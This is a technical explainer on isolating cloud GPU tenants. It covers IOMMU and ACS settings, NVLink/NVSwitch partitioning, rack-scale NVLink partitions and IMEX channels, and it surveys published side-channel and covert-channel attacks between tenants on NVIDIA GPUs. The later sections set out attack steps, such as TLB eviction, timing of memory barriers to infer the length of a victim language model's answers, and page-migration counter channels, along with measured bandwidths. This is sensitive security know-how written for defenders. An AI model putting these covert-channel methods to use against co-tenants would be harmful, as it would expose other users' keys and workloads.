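| Two GPU instances on one GPU | Supported with R570 | Not supported |
| Instances on different GPUs | Not supported | Not supported |

"Not supported" means NVIDIA's driver does not offer the feature. A guest can rewrite its driver, so the provider still needs ACS and the IOMMU to block requests over PCIe.

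### Network cards and GPUDirect RDMA

GPUDirect RDMA lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly, so GPUs in different servers can exchange data without copying it through either host's memory. It needs a compatible card and driver, and either an extra NVIDIA kernel module or DMA-BUF, a Linux feature for sharing memory between devices.

NVIDIA has allowed GPUDirect RDMA from GPU instances since its early MIG guides, even when it ruled out P2P between GPUs. The forum reply suggests that a tenant could use it to train a model across several instances by sending data over the network, though a larger instance would be much more efficient. A ban on P2P between GPUs therefore still allows P2P between GPUs and network cards, which the provider also has to plan for.

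The simplest arrangement is to give each tenant the network card beside its GPU. If C has GPU 6 but B has the card on the same switch, an attack on GPU 6 could come from B's card over the direct route, just as it could from GPU 4. ACS and the IOMMU protect C in the same way.

Several tenants may also share one card through virtual functions. With ATS on, the card stores translations for all of them, and the IOMMU does not recheck requests that use them, so the card must keep tenant B's virtual function from using tenant C's translations. Shrivastava (2026) proposes in *PCI/ATS* that Linux check the status of the whole card before allowing ATS on any of its virtual functions, so that an untrusted card cannot gain ATS through one of them.

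## Dividing NVLink and NVSwitch between tenants

With ACS and the IOMMU set correctly, tenant B's GPUs cannot read GPU 6 over PCIe. But NVLink also connects the eight H100s, and neither control covers it, because its traffic never enters a PCIe switch or the root complex. B might therefore still reach C's weights over NVLink.

To use this route, B's driver would create a page-table entry on GPU 4 that refers to memory on GPU 6. When a program used the entry, GPU 4 would send packets through its NVLink ports to an NVSwitch, which forwards traffic between GPUs. The packets would reach GPU 6 unless someone had turned off a link along the way or programmed the switch to reject them.

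In a server with eight H100s, every NVSwitch has links to every GPU, so the wiring itself does not separate tenants. The server has four NVSwitches, and each GPU has 18 links, with four going to each of two switches and five to each of the other two. NVIDIA (2019) describes the wiring in a guide to Fabric Manager, the software that configures the links and switches, and has since updated the guide for newer GPUs.

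By default, Fabric Manager joins all eight GPUs into one memory fabric, which suits a server with a single user. A provider with several tenants has to divide the GPUs into NVLink partitions, sets of GPUs that may exchange P2P traffic over NVLink. On the example server, GPUs 0 to 3 should form one partition and GPUs 4 and 5 another. GPUs 6 and 7 need no NVLink traffic.

### Who controls the switches

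NVIDIA's guide covers three ways to share the switches among virtual machines:

| Model | Who controls the switches | What a guest sees | What stops a GPU outside the partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full passthrough | The guest, within limits that the hypervisor enforces | Its GPUs and its own switches | Blocked links and a filter on the switches' registers |
| Shared NVSwitch | A trusted service virtual machine | Only its GPUs | Switch routing that denies access |
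| vGPU | The host | Only virtual functions of its GPUs | Switch routing that denies access |

According to NVIDIA, trusted software must control the switches that separate tenants. Full passthrough seems to break this rule, because the guest runs Fabric Manager and configures its own switches. The hypervisor has to restrict what the guest can do with those switches.

Suppose the example server had A100s, which have 12 links each, two to each of six switches. B would receive GPUs 4 and 5 and one switch, but that switch would also have links to the other six GPUs. The hypervisor would start B's virtual machine as follows:

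1. It selects an unused set of GPUs and switches.
2. It resets them.
3. On GPUs 4 and 5, it blocks the ten links that lead to the other five switches.
4. On B's switch, it blocks the twelve links that lead to other tenants' GPUs. It intercepts the guest's access to the switch's control registers so that B cannot turn these links back on.
5. It leaves out any IOMMU mapping between the GPUs and the switch.
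6. It makes sure that no other PCIe device under B's control can reach the switch.
7. It starts the guest without resetting the GPUs again.

The filter in step 4 covers only register accesses by the CPU, so steps 5 and 6 keep other devices from bypassing it. If B's network card could write to the switch over PCIe, B could use the card to change the switch's registers without going through the filter. VFIO normally maps all of a virtual machine's devices so that they can reach one another, so the provider has to make an exception for the switches and keep ACS on to enforce it. The network card can keep its access to the GPUs, which it needs for GPUDirect RDMA.

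NVIDIA does not explain the last step, but another reset might undo the link settings from step 3. When the guest shuts down, the hypervisor resets its GPUs and switches. If the guest reboots, the hypervisor repeats the sequence with the same devices.

### The bandwidth cost of separate switches

Giving each tenant its own switches leaves many links unused. Each A100 link carries 50 GB/s, counting both directions, which gives these totals for an eight-GPU server:

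| GPUs in the virtual machine | Switches under full passthrough | Links per GPU under full passthrough | Bandwidth per GPU under full passthrough | Bandwidth per GPU under shared NVSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 12 of 12 | 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| 4 | 3 | 6 of 12 | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| 2 | 1 | 2 of 12 | 100 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| 1 | 0 | 0 of 12 | None | None |

The two-GPU machine loses the most bandwidth. Its GPUs can send each other 50 GB/s in each direction, only about 1.6 times what an A100's PCIe link carries. Sending 10 GB from one of B's GPUs to the other after a training step would take 0.2 seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds over all twelve links. With four such machines, the server would use 16 of its 96 GPU links, and two of its six switches would be idle.

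Shared NVSwitch avoids this loss because several tenants can use the same switch. On the older V100, two-GPU and four-GPU machines still lost one link in six under this model, because the switches could reset ports only in pairs.

NVIDIA's guide is inconsistent about which machine sizes full passthrough allows on newer GPUs. In the overview, NVIDIA warns that four-GPU machines on the H100 have uneven NVLink bandwidth and says a B200 server can hold only two two-GPU machines. But the guide's tables list only eight-GPU and one-GPU machines for both. The H100's wiring could support four-GPU machines, because with two of the four switches each GPU would keep 8, 9 or 10 links, depending on which switches the machine received. It is still safer to plan from the tables, because they specify which devices to assign. The tables rule out full passthrough for A and B on the example server. NVIDIA recommends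 shared NVSwitch, which supports machines with one, two, four or eight GPUs on every generation.

### Shared NVSwitch on the example server

Under shared NVSwitch, the provider runs Fabric Manager in a service virtual machine that controls all four switches. Tenants receive their GPUs by passthrough and cannot see the switches.

Fabric Manager identifies each GPU by its module ID, a number for its physical position, which may differ from its number in other software. Denneman, in *Topology-Aware Multi-GPU VM Placement*, lists both sets of numbers for an eight-GPU server. If the example server has the same layout, its tenants fit the H100's default partitions:

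| Tenant | GPUs | Module IDs | Default partition | NVLinks per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–3 | 1–4 | 1 | 18 |
| B | 4–5 | 5 and 7 | 5 | 18 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| D and E | 7 | 8 | 14 | 0 |

To start B's machine, the hypervisor sends Fabric Manager a request to activate partition 5. Fabric Manager rejects the request if another active partition already uses either GPU. Otherwise, it programs the switches to carry traffic between GPUs 4 and 5 and to block access to all other GPUs. The hypervisor then starts the guest. When B leaves, the hypervisor shuts down the guest, deactivates the partition and makes sure the GPUs are reset.

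The A100 needs more steps. The hypervisor resets the GPUs and temporarily assigns them to the service virtual machine, where Fabric Manager prepares their links. The hypervisor then moves the GPUs to the guest without resetting them again, because another reset would leave the links inactive.

A tenant on an H100 has slightly more contact with the trusted software. The guest's GPUs send special packets over NVLink to Fabric Manager, partly because some workloads need the switch settings to change while they run. B controls the guest's driver, so it might be able to influence those packets. If so, a flaw in how Fabric Manager handles them could let B attack the software that separates the tenants.

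If Fabric Manager crashes, the switches keep their settings and active guests can continue to use NVLink. After restarting Fabric Manager in recovery mode, the hypervisor has 60 seconds to send it a list of the active partitions. Fabric Manager then enables routing only for those partitions. The provider needs to keep this list accurate because Fabric Manager cannot detect which guests stopped while it was down.

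The provider can check the result with nvswitch-audit, a tool that reads the switches' routing tables and counts the links between each pair of GPUs. On the example server, it should find links between GPUs 4 and 5 and none from either to GPU 6. NVIDIA recommends running it whenever a partition starts or stops, but it does not work on the B200 or B300.

### Fixed partition sizes

The H100's default partitions contain one, two, four or eight GPUs, and only certain combinations are available. This can leave GPUs idle even when enough are free to meet a tenant's request.

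Denneman gives an example in which a provider places two virtual machines with two GPUs each. If one uses modules 5 and 7 and the other uses modules 6 and 8, a four-GPU machine can still use modules 1 to 4. If they instead use modules 2 and 4 and modules 5 and 7, the four free GPUs do not form a default partition. Denneman describes how vSphere, VMware's system for running virtual machines, chooses placements that preserve larger partitions.

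Physical limits only partly determine these combinations, because a provider can define its own partitions in a configuration file. NVIDIA's sample file includes a four-GPU partition with modules 1, 2, 5 and 6. The provider needs to check such a file carefully, because the switches enforce whatever boundary it contains.

Kubernetes can use Fabric Manager partitions for containers as well as virtual machines. Its *Fabric Manager partitioning* requires the GPUs assigned to a request to match one partition exactly. If modules 1 and 2 form one partition and modules 3 and 4 another, a request that receives modules 1 and 3 fails before its container starts. The feature does not support MIG instances.

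### vGPU and MIG

When a provider uses vGPU, Fabric Manager runs on the host and initially blocks all traffic between GPUs. The hypervisor chooses a virtual function on each GPU for the guest and asks Fabric Manager to activate a partition with those functions. The hypervisor must do this even for a guest with a single vGPU. Only one virtual function can use a GPU's NVLinks at a time, and NVIDIA does not support NVLink transfers between different virtual machines.

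According to NVIDIA's *Peer-To-Peer (P2P) CUDA Transfers*, vGPUs in the same virtual machine can use P2P only over NVLink, and only if they are time-sliced and have all the memory of their physical GPUs. B could use P2P between two full-memory vGPUs on GPUs 4 and 5. D could not use it with a vGPU that has half the memory of GPU 7, or with a MIG-backed vGPU of any size.

On the A100, a guest with several vGPUs loses P2P over NVLink if an administrator enables unified virtual memory for it, which gives a program one address space across CPU and GPU memory. The H100 and later GPUs don't have this restriction.

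MIG blocks P2P transfers between GPUs, including those over NVLink. On an A100 server, enabling MIG shuts down the links between the GPU and the switches, and disabling it restores them if Fabric Manager is running.

NVIDIA is less clear about the H100 and later GPUs. In one part of the Fabric Manager guide, it states that their links "will stay active during MIG mode", and in another that MIG prevents the links from being set up. Programs lose P2P over NVLink either way, but if the links stay active, the provider has less reason to treat MIG mode itself as a physical barrier. The provider should put GPU 7 in its own one-GPU partition so that the switches deny access as well.

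In vGPU mode, if one GPU in a multi-GPU partition is in MIG mode, activating the partition fails on an A100 server but succeeds on an H100 server. A successful activation therefore does not prove that NVLink works.

### Partitions across a rack

NVLink can also connect GPUs in different servers. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 is a rack with nine trays of switches and 18 servers, called compute trays, which hold 72 Blackwell GPUs in total. Each server normally runs its own operating system, but a program on one can read GPU memory on another. NVIDIA calls the full set of servers that can communicate this way an NVLink domain.

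The rack normally starts with a default partition in which all 72 GPUs can communicate. NVIDIA's partition guide for the GB200 (2025) describes how an administrator can replace this partition with smaller ones. The management software configures routing on the GPUs and switches and gives each GPU a partition key. Only GPUs with the same key can communicate. A GPU can belong to only one partition at a time, and a partition can span any set of servers in the domain.

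Suppose A and B outgrow the example server, and each rents half of such a rack. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how to make this division:

1. The administrator deletes the default partition.
2. The administrator creates two empty partitions.
3. The administrator adds 36 GPUs to each one.
4. The administrator resets the GPUs or restarts their servers.

The change disrupts running work, so NVIDIA advises administrators to pause users' jobs first. The final reset also matters for checking the result. In NVIDIA's example, GPUs in partition 1 reported numbers such as 553811970 instead of 1 until the reset. A GPU can also report a successful connection after an administrator removes it from a partition, because its status is out of date. The provider should therefore check membership on the switches instead of relying on the tenant's server.

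An administrator can turn off the default partition so that no GPUs communicate at startup. This is safer with hostile tenants, because if the administrator forgets to create a partition, the tenants' GPUs stay disconnected instead of being connected to everyone else's.

A provider can define partitions by individual GPU or by physical slot in the rack. If it uses slots, a server that a technician moves into one of B's slots during a repair joins B's partition, even if it previously belonged to A. The provider therefore has to include such repairs in its security checks.

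#### When GPUs share a processor

NVLink partitions do not cover every route between GPUs in these racks. Each GB200 tray has two Grace processors, and each processor connects to two GPUs through a separate chip-to-chip link. Extended GPU Memory (EGM) lets those GPUs use part of the processor's memory as extra space.

With EGM on, both GPUs can access that memory without the second stage of address translation in the SMMU, the Arm counterpart to an IOMMU. If the two GPUs belong to different tenants, NVIDIA warns that "the isolation boundary is violated", even when the tenants have separate virtual machines and NVLink partitions. These accesses use the chip-to-chip link, so the rules on the NVLink switches don't affect them.

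NVIDIA recommends enabling EGM only when each partition consists of whole compute trays, and disabling it when tenants share a tray. NVIDIA's guide gives the same command, with EGM set to false, for both enabling and disabling it, so the provider should confirm the setting with nvidia-smi.

NVIDIA also gives conflicting information about whether partitions can share a CPU. It states that a domain can have 72 partitions with one GPU each, which would put two partitions on every CPU, but elsewhere in the guide it answers "No" to whether partitions can share one. Giving each hostile tenant whole trays avoids both problems.

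### IMEX: sharing memory between servers

Belonging to the same partition gives GPUs a path to each other, but a program on one server still has to find the right memory on another. NVIDIA's Import/Export Service (IMEX) handles this. Suppose A's program on one server wants to use data on a second:

1. A program on the second server allocates GPU memory and creates a handle for sharing it. The GPU driver gives the memory a fabric address, which identifies it across the NVLink domain.
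2. The program sends the handle to A's program on the first server.
3. That program asks its own GPU driver to import the memory.
4. The IMEX services on the two servers exchange the mapping information over the ordinary network.
5. The driver on the first server maps one of the program's virtual addresses to the fabric address.
6. When the program reads that virtual address, its GPU fetches the data over NVLink.

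An IMEX domain is a group of servers whose IMEX services can work together. NVIDIA's *Deployment Models* describes domains that cover the whole rack, one NVLink partition or one job. A rack-wide domain is simplest. A domain for each partition avoids confusing errors, but the administrator has to reconfigure it when the partition changes. A domain for each job confines failures to that job, but the scheduler has to start and stop the IMEX service for every job.

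#### Separating users with channels

Several users can also share an IMEX domain through separate channels. Each channel appears on a server as a device file, and each user should have access to exactly one.

NVIDIA's *IMEX Channels* gives an example in which channels fail to isolate two users from each other. The first user has channel 1 and the second has channel 2, but both can also open channel 0. The driver always picks the lowest channel a user can access, so it puts both on channel 0. Removing channel 0, or their access to it, fixes the problem. The administrator also has to give each user the same channel on every server and recreate the channels after a reboot.

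Kubernetes automates much of this work with ComputeDomains, which group the servers that run one job. Kubernetes' *ComputeDomains* describes a default mode that creates a separate IMEX domain for each group. In another mode, the administrator runs IMEX on the servers directly. Groups in the same IMEX domain then share channel 0 unless the administrator turns on an early-stage feature that gives each group its own channels. Without that feature, a provider using this mode should not put competing tenants in the same IMEX domain.

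Giving every job its own IMEX domain can waste GPUs, because a server can run only one IMEX service at a time. NVIDIA gives the example of a six-GPU job on servers with four GPUs each. If the job uses two servers, two GPUs become unavailable to other ComputeDomains. If it uses one GPU on each of six servers, 18 GPUs become unavailable. Separate channels can reduce this waste by letting several jobs use the same service, but this weakens fault isolation.

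### When a provider needs NVLink partitions

NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management* advises using the default partition in most cases, unless some workloads have strong security requirements. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* adds that the job scheduler and IMEX domains often provide enough isolation.

The main argument for this advice is that fixed partitions can leave GPUs idle. If A has a 36-GPU partition but uses only 20 GPUs, B cannot use the other 16 for its own job until an administrator changes the partitions, which disrupts work. IMEX domains can change with every job. NVIDIA argues that fixed partitions could provide security but "would drastically inhibit resource utilization".

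Whether IMEX is enough depends on who controls the servers. In a company cluster where users run containers and administrators control the drivers, users must go through the driver and IMEX to reach memory on another server, so a scheduler that assigns domains and channels correctly can isolate their jobs from one another.

When a cloud tenant has its own virtual machines or bare-metal servers, IMEX runs on those servers and relies on their GPU drivers, which the tenant can replace. A hostile tenant might skip IMEX and map another tenant's fabric address directly. NVIDIA describes an NVLink partition as a hardware boundary, and the software that manages it runs on the rack's switches, outside the tenant's servers. The provider should therefore give A and B separate partitions and treat IMEX as an additional control inside each one.

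NVIDIA warns that partitions do not isolate storage or networks other than NVLink, so A and B still need separate protection for the network cards and drives that connect to their servers.

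## Information leaks between tenants on one GPU

Page tables, MIG instances, the IOMMU and NVLink partitions stop one tenant from reading another's memory, but they don't stop a tenant from timing its own work. Tenant D may be able to infer what tenant E is doing on GPU 7 from delays in D's own work.

### How a shared structure leaks activity

Suppose D and E share a TLB, the cache of recent address translations. The GPU divides a large TLB into sets of eight entries, and a hash of the virtual address determines which set holds a translation. D can watch one set as follows:

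1. D reads from eight pages whose translations all belong in that set, which fills it.
2. E's program runs. If it needs a translation that belongs in the same set, the GPU evicts one of D's to make room.
3. D reads its eight pages again and times each read. If the GPU evicted a translation, it has to go through the page tables again, so that read takes longer.

The difference is easy to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that reads on an A30 took fewer than 850 clock cycles when a TLB held the translation, and nearly always more than 1,250 when none did.

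D learns from a slow read only that E used some address in that set, which is almost useless by itself. But D can repeat the measurement hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the results form a pattern called a trace. The attacker usually runs a list of likely programs beforehand, records a trace of each, and trains a classifier to match the victim's trace to one of them. Accuracy figures from such tests cover only the programs on the list, so they don't show how well the attack would work against a victim running something else.

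This is a side channel, because E does nothing to help. In a covert channel, a program on E's side causes the delays on purpose to send a message. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a trojan hidden in a machine-learning framework. Such a program can send any data it can read, including weights, but the attacker first has to get it into E's software.

Some leaks also require both tenants to run at once. For example, one tenant's traffic on a PCIe link slows another's only while both are using the link. Under time-slicing, where tenants take turns, an attacker needs a structure that preserves a trace of the previous turn, such as a TLB, which keeps its entries after a program stops.

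Researchers have found leaks of both kinds on NVIDIA GPUs. Zhang and colleagues published the first attack on MIG in 2023. *Veiled Pathways*, by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, examined the PCIe link and the memory clock in 2024. Three more studies followed in 2026.

| Study | Shared structure | GPU | Separation between tenants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-level TLB | A30, A100 | MIG |
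| Miao and colleagues | PCIe link | A100 | MIG |
| Miao and colleagues | Memory clock | RTX 3080 | MPS |
| Jin and colleagues | Last-level TLB | A10 | Virtual machines with time-sliced vGPUs |
| Gu and colleagues | Handling of memory barriers in the L2 cache | H100, H200 | MIG |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page-migration counters and GPU driver | GH200 | MIG, with containers |

### Address translation

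NVIDIA promised in its A100 documents that each MIG instance would have a separate path through the entire memory system. Zhang and colleagues tested this by working out the structure of the TLBs, first with MIG off and then inside an instance. The last-level TLB had the same size and layout both times, and further tests confirmed that every instance used all of it.

On these GPUs, the last-level TLB has two halves. The sender, in one instance, evicts translations from the first half to send a 0 and from the second half to send a 1. The receiver, in another instance, repeatedly times reads that depend on each half and detects which ones slow down.

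Between two equal instances on an A30, this channel carried 31.47 kilobits per second (kbps) with an average error rate of 0.21%. At 18 kbps there were no errors. The researchers then used several of their own accounts to rent instances on a single A100 from Puzl Cloud, a commercial provider, and reached almost the same speed. When the sending tenant was also training an image-recognition model, the speed fell to 25.42 kbps and the error rate rose to 0.47%.

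The channel had little noise because ordinary AI programs hardly use the last-level TLB. The TLBs one level up can cover 64 GB, more than the memory of any instance the researchers considered. But this low use also means that a victim leaves few traces for a side channel once its program is running. Zhang and colleagues therefore watched the first 30 seconds, when a program loads its model and data. They identified with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks the victim was using, even when the victim's model or data differed from those in the classifier's training examples.

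*Behind Bars*, by Gu and colleagues, cites an NVIDIA statement that the company has closed the TLB side channel on Hopper, the generation of the H100. D and E should therefore not have this leak between their MIG instances on GPU 7, although tenants sharing an A30 or A100 still do.

#### Between virtual machines

Jin and colleagues showed that a shared TLB also leaks information between virtual machines that take turns on a GPU. On their own server, they gave the attacker and the victim each a third of an A10, with 8 GB of memory, to match one of Microsoft's products.

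The attacker fills the TLB during one of its turns and checks it during the next, after the victim has run. A turn typically lasted about two milliseconds, long enough for a graphics program to use most of the TLB's 256 sets, so knowing which sets the victim used reveals little. The researchers instead estimated how many of the eight entries in each set the victim had displaced. The vGPU software made the patterns easier to recognize by giving a program the same virtual addresses on every run.

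In one experiment, the victim opened websites in Microsoft's Edge browser, which uses the GPU to draw pages. A classifier trained on traces from the attacker's own virtual machine identified the site from among 100 with an average accuracy of 91%. It was right every time for 44 sites, but only 45% of the time for the two worst. Some of its mistakes were between sites run by the same company, such as outlook.com and live.com.

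In the other experiment, the victim played the shooting game Counter-Strike 2 on a rented virtual machine. The attacker joined the same game and rented a share of the victim's GPU. The attacker then moved near possible hiding places while watching the TLB, and on each of four maps identified which of six places the victim was hiding in. The published results cover only one hiding place per map, so they don't establish how often the method fails.

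Other virtual machines on the GPU would add noise, so a fully booked GPU would be harder to attack. Jin and colleagues expect little noise in practice, because providers put few tenants on each GPU and customers release expensive machines when they finish.

Neither experiment involved an AI model, and the results may not apply to one. Jin and colleagues report that memory allocated through a graphics interface such as Vulkan uses 64 KB pages. With pages of that size, the A10's second-level TLBs cover only 1 GB each, compared with 32 GB for the 2 MB pages that CUDA normally uses. An AI program using CUDA would therefore need the last-level TLB much less often, and would probably leave a weaker pattern.

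### The PCIe link and the memory clock

Miao and colleagues divided an A100 into seven instances, which share one PCIe link, and timed copies from host memory to one of them. The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of instances copying data.

A sender in one instance can use this delay to signal a receiver in another. The sender copies data to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0, and the receiver reads each bit by timing its own copies. The fastest version carried 6.8 kbps with a 3.3% error rate.

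The side channel depends on how the victim runs its model. If a model is too large for an instance's memory, software can keep its weights on the host and copy in the parts each layer needs. The amount and timing of this PCIe traffic differ from model to model. Miao and colleagues measured the traffic every 20 milliseconds through an NVIDIA monitoring library that needs no administrator rights, and identified with 93.75% accuracy which of 12 language models the victim was running. Gu and colleagues object that a model that fits in GPU memory causes very little PCIe traffic while it answers users, so this method would reveal much less about it.

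The memory clock is a far slower channel. On an idle RTX 3080, a desktop GPU, the memory ran at 405 MHz, and launching even an empty kernel raised this to 9,251 MHz. Two programs sharing the GPU through MPS could communicate if one controlled how long the clock stayed high and the other read the clock speed through the monitoring library. The rate was only 0.5 bits per second, so sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about eight and a half minutes.

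The clock result implies that hardware designers can't stop the leak by dividing the memory between tenants if one clock still drives all of it. But Miao and colleagues demonstrated this channel only under MPS, not between MIG instances.

### Memory barriers between MIG instances

The L2 cache should separate tenants more safely, because MIG gives each instance its own part. Gu and colleagues confirmed that D's reads and writes on an H100 cannot evict E's data from the cache, but they also found a different effect that crosses the boundary.

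A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program finish its earlier reads and writes before it starts later ones. Programs use barriers when several threads must see changes in the right order. The driver also issues them, for example each time a program launches a kernel. A barrier should affect only the instance that issued it.

Gu and colleagues ran a simple counting loop in one instance and used NVIDIA's profiler to record its requests to the L2 cache. The loop made about 2,000 requests when the other instance was idle. When a program in the other instance launched kernels repeatedly, the count rose to about 43,000, and nearly all the extra requests were barriers. They attribute this to a barrier from one instance triggering work in every instance's part of the cache. Providers normally don't let tenants use the profiler, so the researchers looked for a way to detect the barriers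 by timing alone.

Ordinary reads slowed down, but too irregularly to be useful. A type of read that appears to enforce stricter ordering gave a much clearer signal. With thousands of threads reading at once, the average read time rose by about 0.7%, or roughly 11 cycles in 1,570.

#### From barriers to the length of an answer

Suppose E runs a language model in one instance of GPU 7 and D rents the other. D can estimate the length of E's answers:

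1. E's model first processes the whole prompt. The kernels in this stage tend to run for longer, so launches are relatively far apart.
2. The model then generates the answer one token at a time. Each token requires many short kernels, so launches come much more often.
3. Each launch issues barriers, which slightly slow D's reads.
4. D records the slowdowns and finds the period when they are most frequent.
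5. D divides the length of that period by the time the model needs per token.

In the experiments, the victim ran GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small public model that launched about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt. Generating 30 to 32 tokens took around 1.7 to 1.9 seconds, so each additional token took nearly 0.06 seconds. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers found the exact length 97.4% of the time.

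The duration of the first stage can also reveal the length of the prompt, though not for every model. Llama 3.2 1B processes a prompt too quickly for the attacker to measure the duration well. An attacker who learns the lengths of both the prompt and the answer may be able to guess the type of task, but does not learn any of the words. For instance, a long prompt with a short answer suggests a summary.

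Gu and colleagues also identified which of 20 language models the victim was running, scoring 94.28% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. They scored 98.4% when identifying which of five social networks a search program was processing.

#### Limits of the barrier attack

The 97.4% figure assumes that the model answers one prompt at a time (a batch size of one). A busy service usually processes several at once. The attacker can then see when answers finish, but cannot reliably match a length to a particular prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that small instances mostly serve individual users, for whom a batch size of one is common. This is plausible for E's small job, but a provider shouldn't assume that every tenant in an instance works this way.

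The attacker also has to know the model and measure its normal speed beforehand, although the attack that identifies the model may help with this.

Other tenants make the measurements less accurate because D cannot tell whose barriers caused a delay. As a covert channel, the method carried up to 1.57 kbps when only the sender and receiver were active. With two other busy programs on the GPU, each launching 3,000 kernels a second, the rate fell by about half, to 0.77 kbps.

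The results on an H200 matched those on the H100. On the older A30 and A100, barriers still crossed between instances, but launching a kernel did not trigger them. The covert channel therefore worked on those GPUs, but the side channels did not. Changing the driver or CUDA version made no difference on either generation.

MIG divides the L2 cache between instances, but the researchers also found one case in which an instance can evict another's cached data. When a program shuts down its GPU context, the GPU empties the L2 cache of every instance. Gu and colleagues consider this hard to use for spying, because most programs shut down their context only when they exit. But D could start and stop contexts continuously, which might slow E by forcing it to fetch its data from DRAM again.

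### Page migration on Grace Hopper

On Grace Hopper (GH200), a fast link lets GPU programs use CPU memory directly, but reading it is slower than reading the GPU's own memory. The GPU therefore counts how often programs access each 2 MB region of CPU memory. After 256 accesses to a region, the driver moves the most recently used 64 KB page into GPU memory.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues worked out in *PAGE404* that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. All MIG instances share them. When a set is full and a program uses a new region, the GPU reassigns a counter from another region, and that region's count is lost.

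A program in E's instance can use this to send one bit to D:

1. D reads one of its own pages nearly 256 times.
2. To send a 1, E's program reads enough other pages to displace D's counter. To send a 0, it does nothing.
3. D makes the last few reads, waits, and times another one.
4. If D's counter survived, the driver has moved the page and the read is fast. D records a 0. If D lost the counter, the page has not moved and the read is slow, so D records a 1.

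The channel reached about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets of counters at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

#### Delays in the shared driver

The host's driver, which all the tenants share, is a second source of leaks. If E's program is launching kernels or allocating memory when D's page is due to move, the driver may take longer to move it. D can measure the delay by counting how many slow reads it makes before the page arrives.

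A covert channel based on these delays carried about 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but only around half of the attempts succeeded. The delays are more useful as a side channel. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used them to identify which of 20 language models a victim was running, with a score of about 94%. When they trained the classifier on a GH200 at a research facility and tested it on one from the cloud provider Lambda, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with 5% for random guessing. The two machines had different drivers, which made this test harder and more realistic than most in this field.

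They also estimated how many tokens a victim's model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens for Google's Gemma 3 1B. The test used 20 prompts and a batch size of one, and most answers had 15 to 128 tokens. The barrier attack on the H100 was more precise.

The researchers could even identify programs that ran only on the CPU, naming the right one of 25 standard benchmarks about 89% of the time. They attribute this to a lock that the driver needs to move a page, which other memory operations may be holding. That explanation seems incomplete, because Linux gives each process its own lock of this kind and the victim's program was a separate process. The measured leak doesn't depend on the explanation, but a provider would need to know the cause to fix it.

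The counters themselves reveal less about typical AI programs. Nazaraliyev and colleagues told ten small GPU programs apart with about 94% accuracy, but only after changing them to keep their data in ordinary host memory. Programs that allocate all their data in GPU memory would not use the counters. The researchers also describe a more detailed attack on programs that do use them. If an attacker's page and a victim's page lie in the same 2 MB region, they share a counter, and the attacker can estimate the victim's access count to within 5%.

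### How much data a covert channel can carry

A channel's raw speed overstates how much data it can deliver, because the sender has to add redundant bits so that the receiver can correct errors. The standard model is a binary symmetric channel, in which every bit has the same chance *e* of arriving flipped. The greatest useful rate, or capacity, is

C = R × (1 − H(e)), where H(e) = −e log<sub>2</sub> e − (1 − e) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − e).

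Here R is the raw rate and H(e) is the fraction of it that error correction uses up. For the counter channel on the GH200, R is 8,500 bits per second and e is 0.015:

- The first term of H is 0.015 × 6.06 = 0.091.
- The second term is 0.985 × 0.0218 = 0.021.
- H is therefore about 0.112, which leaves 0.888 of the raw rate.
- C = 8,500 × 0.888, or about 7,500 bits per second.

This is an approximation because Nazaraliyev and colleagues measured errors by edit distance, which also counts bits the receiver missed or added. These are harder to correct than flipped bits. A practical error-correcting code would also fall somewhat short of the theoretical limit.

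At 7,500 bits per second, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 34 milliseconds. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 140 GB of weights. Sending those 1.12 trillion bits would take about 4.7 years.

Using two sets of counters raises the error rate and leaves about 11,000 useful bits per second, so leaking the weights would still take more than three years. Even over the 31 kbps TLB channel, it would take more than a year.

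A covert channel is therefore a serious threat to keys and passwords but a very poor way to steal a large model. A stolen key may still let the attacker decrypt the weights if they can get an encrypted copy elsewhere. In either case, the attacker needs a cooperating program on the victim's side. If that program can use the internet, it can send data much faster that way, so the covert channel matters most where the victim has blocked outgoing connections.

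### How NVIDIA and AMD responded

NVIDIA has treated most of these findings as matters for future hardware. Zhang and colleagues reported the shared TLB to NVIDIA in October 2022. NVIDIA opened a ticket for its developers, but the researchers had heard nothing more when they published a year later. NVIDIA separately stated that Hopper mitigates the problem.

NVIDIA first asked Jin and colleagues to keep their findings on the attack between virtual machines private. It lifted the embargo in March 2025 after deciding that the issue was "not a bug", and said that newer GPUs would isolate the TLB better. A customer who rents part of an A10 is equally exposed whether or not NVIDIA intended this behavior, though NVIDIA's reasoning makes sense if a bug means that the hardware works differently from its design.

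Miao and colleagues reported their channels to NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receiving the report. Gu and colleagues reported the barrier attack in June 2025. NVIDIA asked for a three-month embargo and lifted it that October, without giving details of any fix for Hopper. It told the researchers that Blackwell, the next generation, isolates instances from each other more strongly, which makes the signal harder to separate from noise. This suggests that Blackwell weakens the leak without removing it, but the researchers report no tests on a Blackwell GPU.

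Gu and colleagues had no AMD GPUs to test, but they also contacted AMD because the MI300X's CPX mode divides a GPU in a similar way. AMD conducted its own investigation of the attack and said it planned to publish a security brief advising customers to follow established practices against side channels. AMD's reply, as they report it, does not establish whether the attack works on the MI300X.

NVIDIA responded most firmly to *PAGE404*. It acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue, because the leak is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink.

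Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. They are right, since the leaks come from the counters and the driver, which the tenants share anyway. They add that tenants on a machine with several GH200s could still affect each other through the driver.

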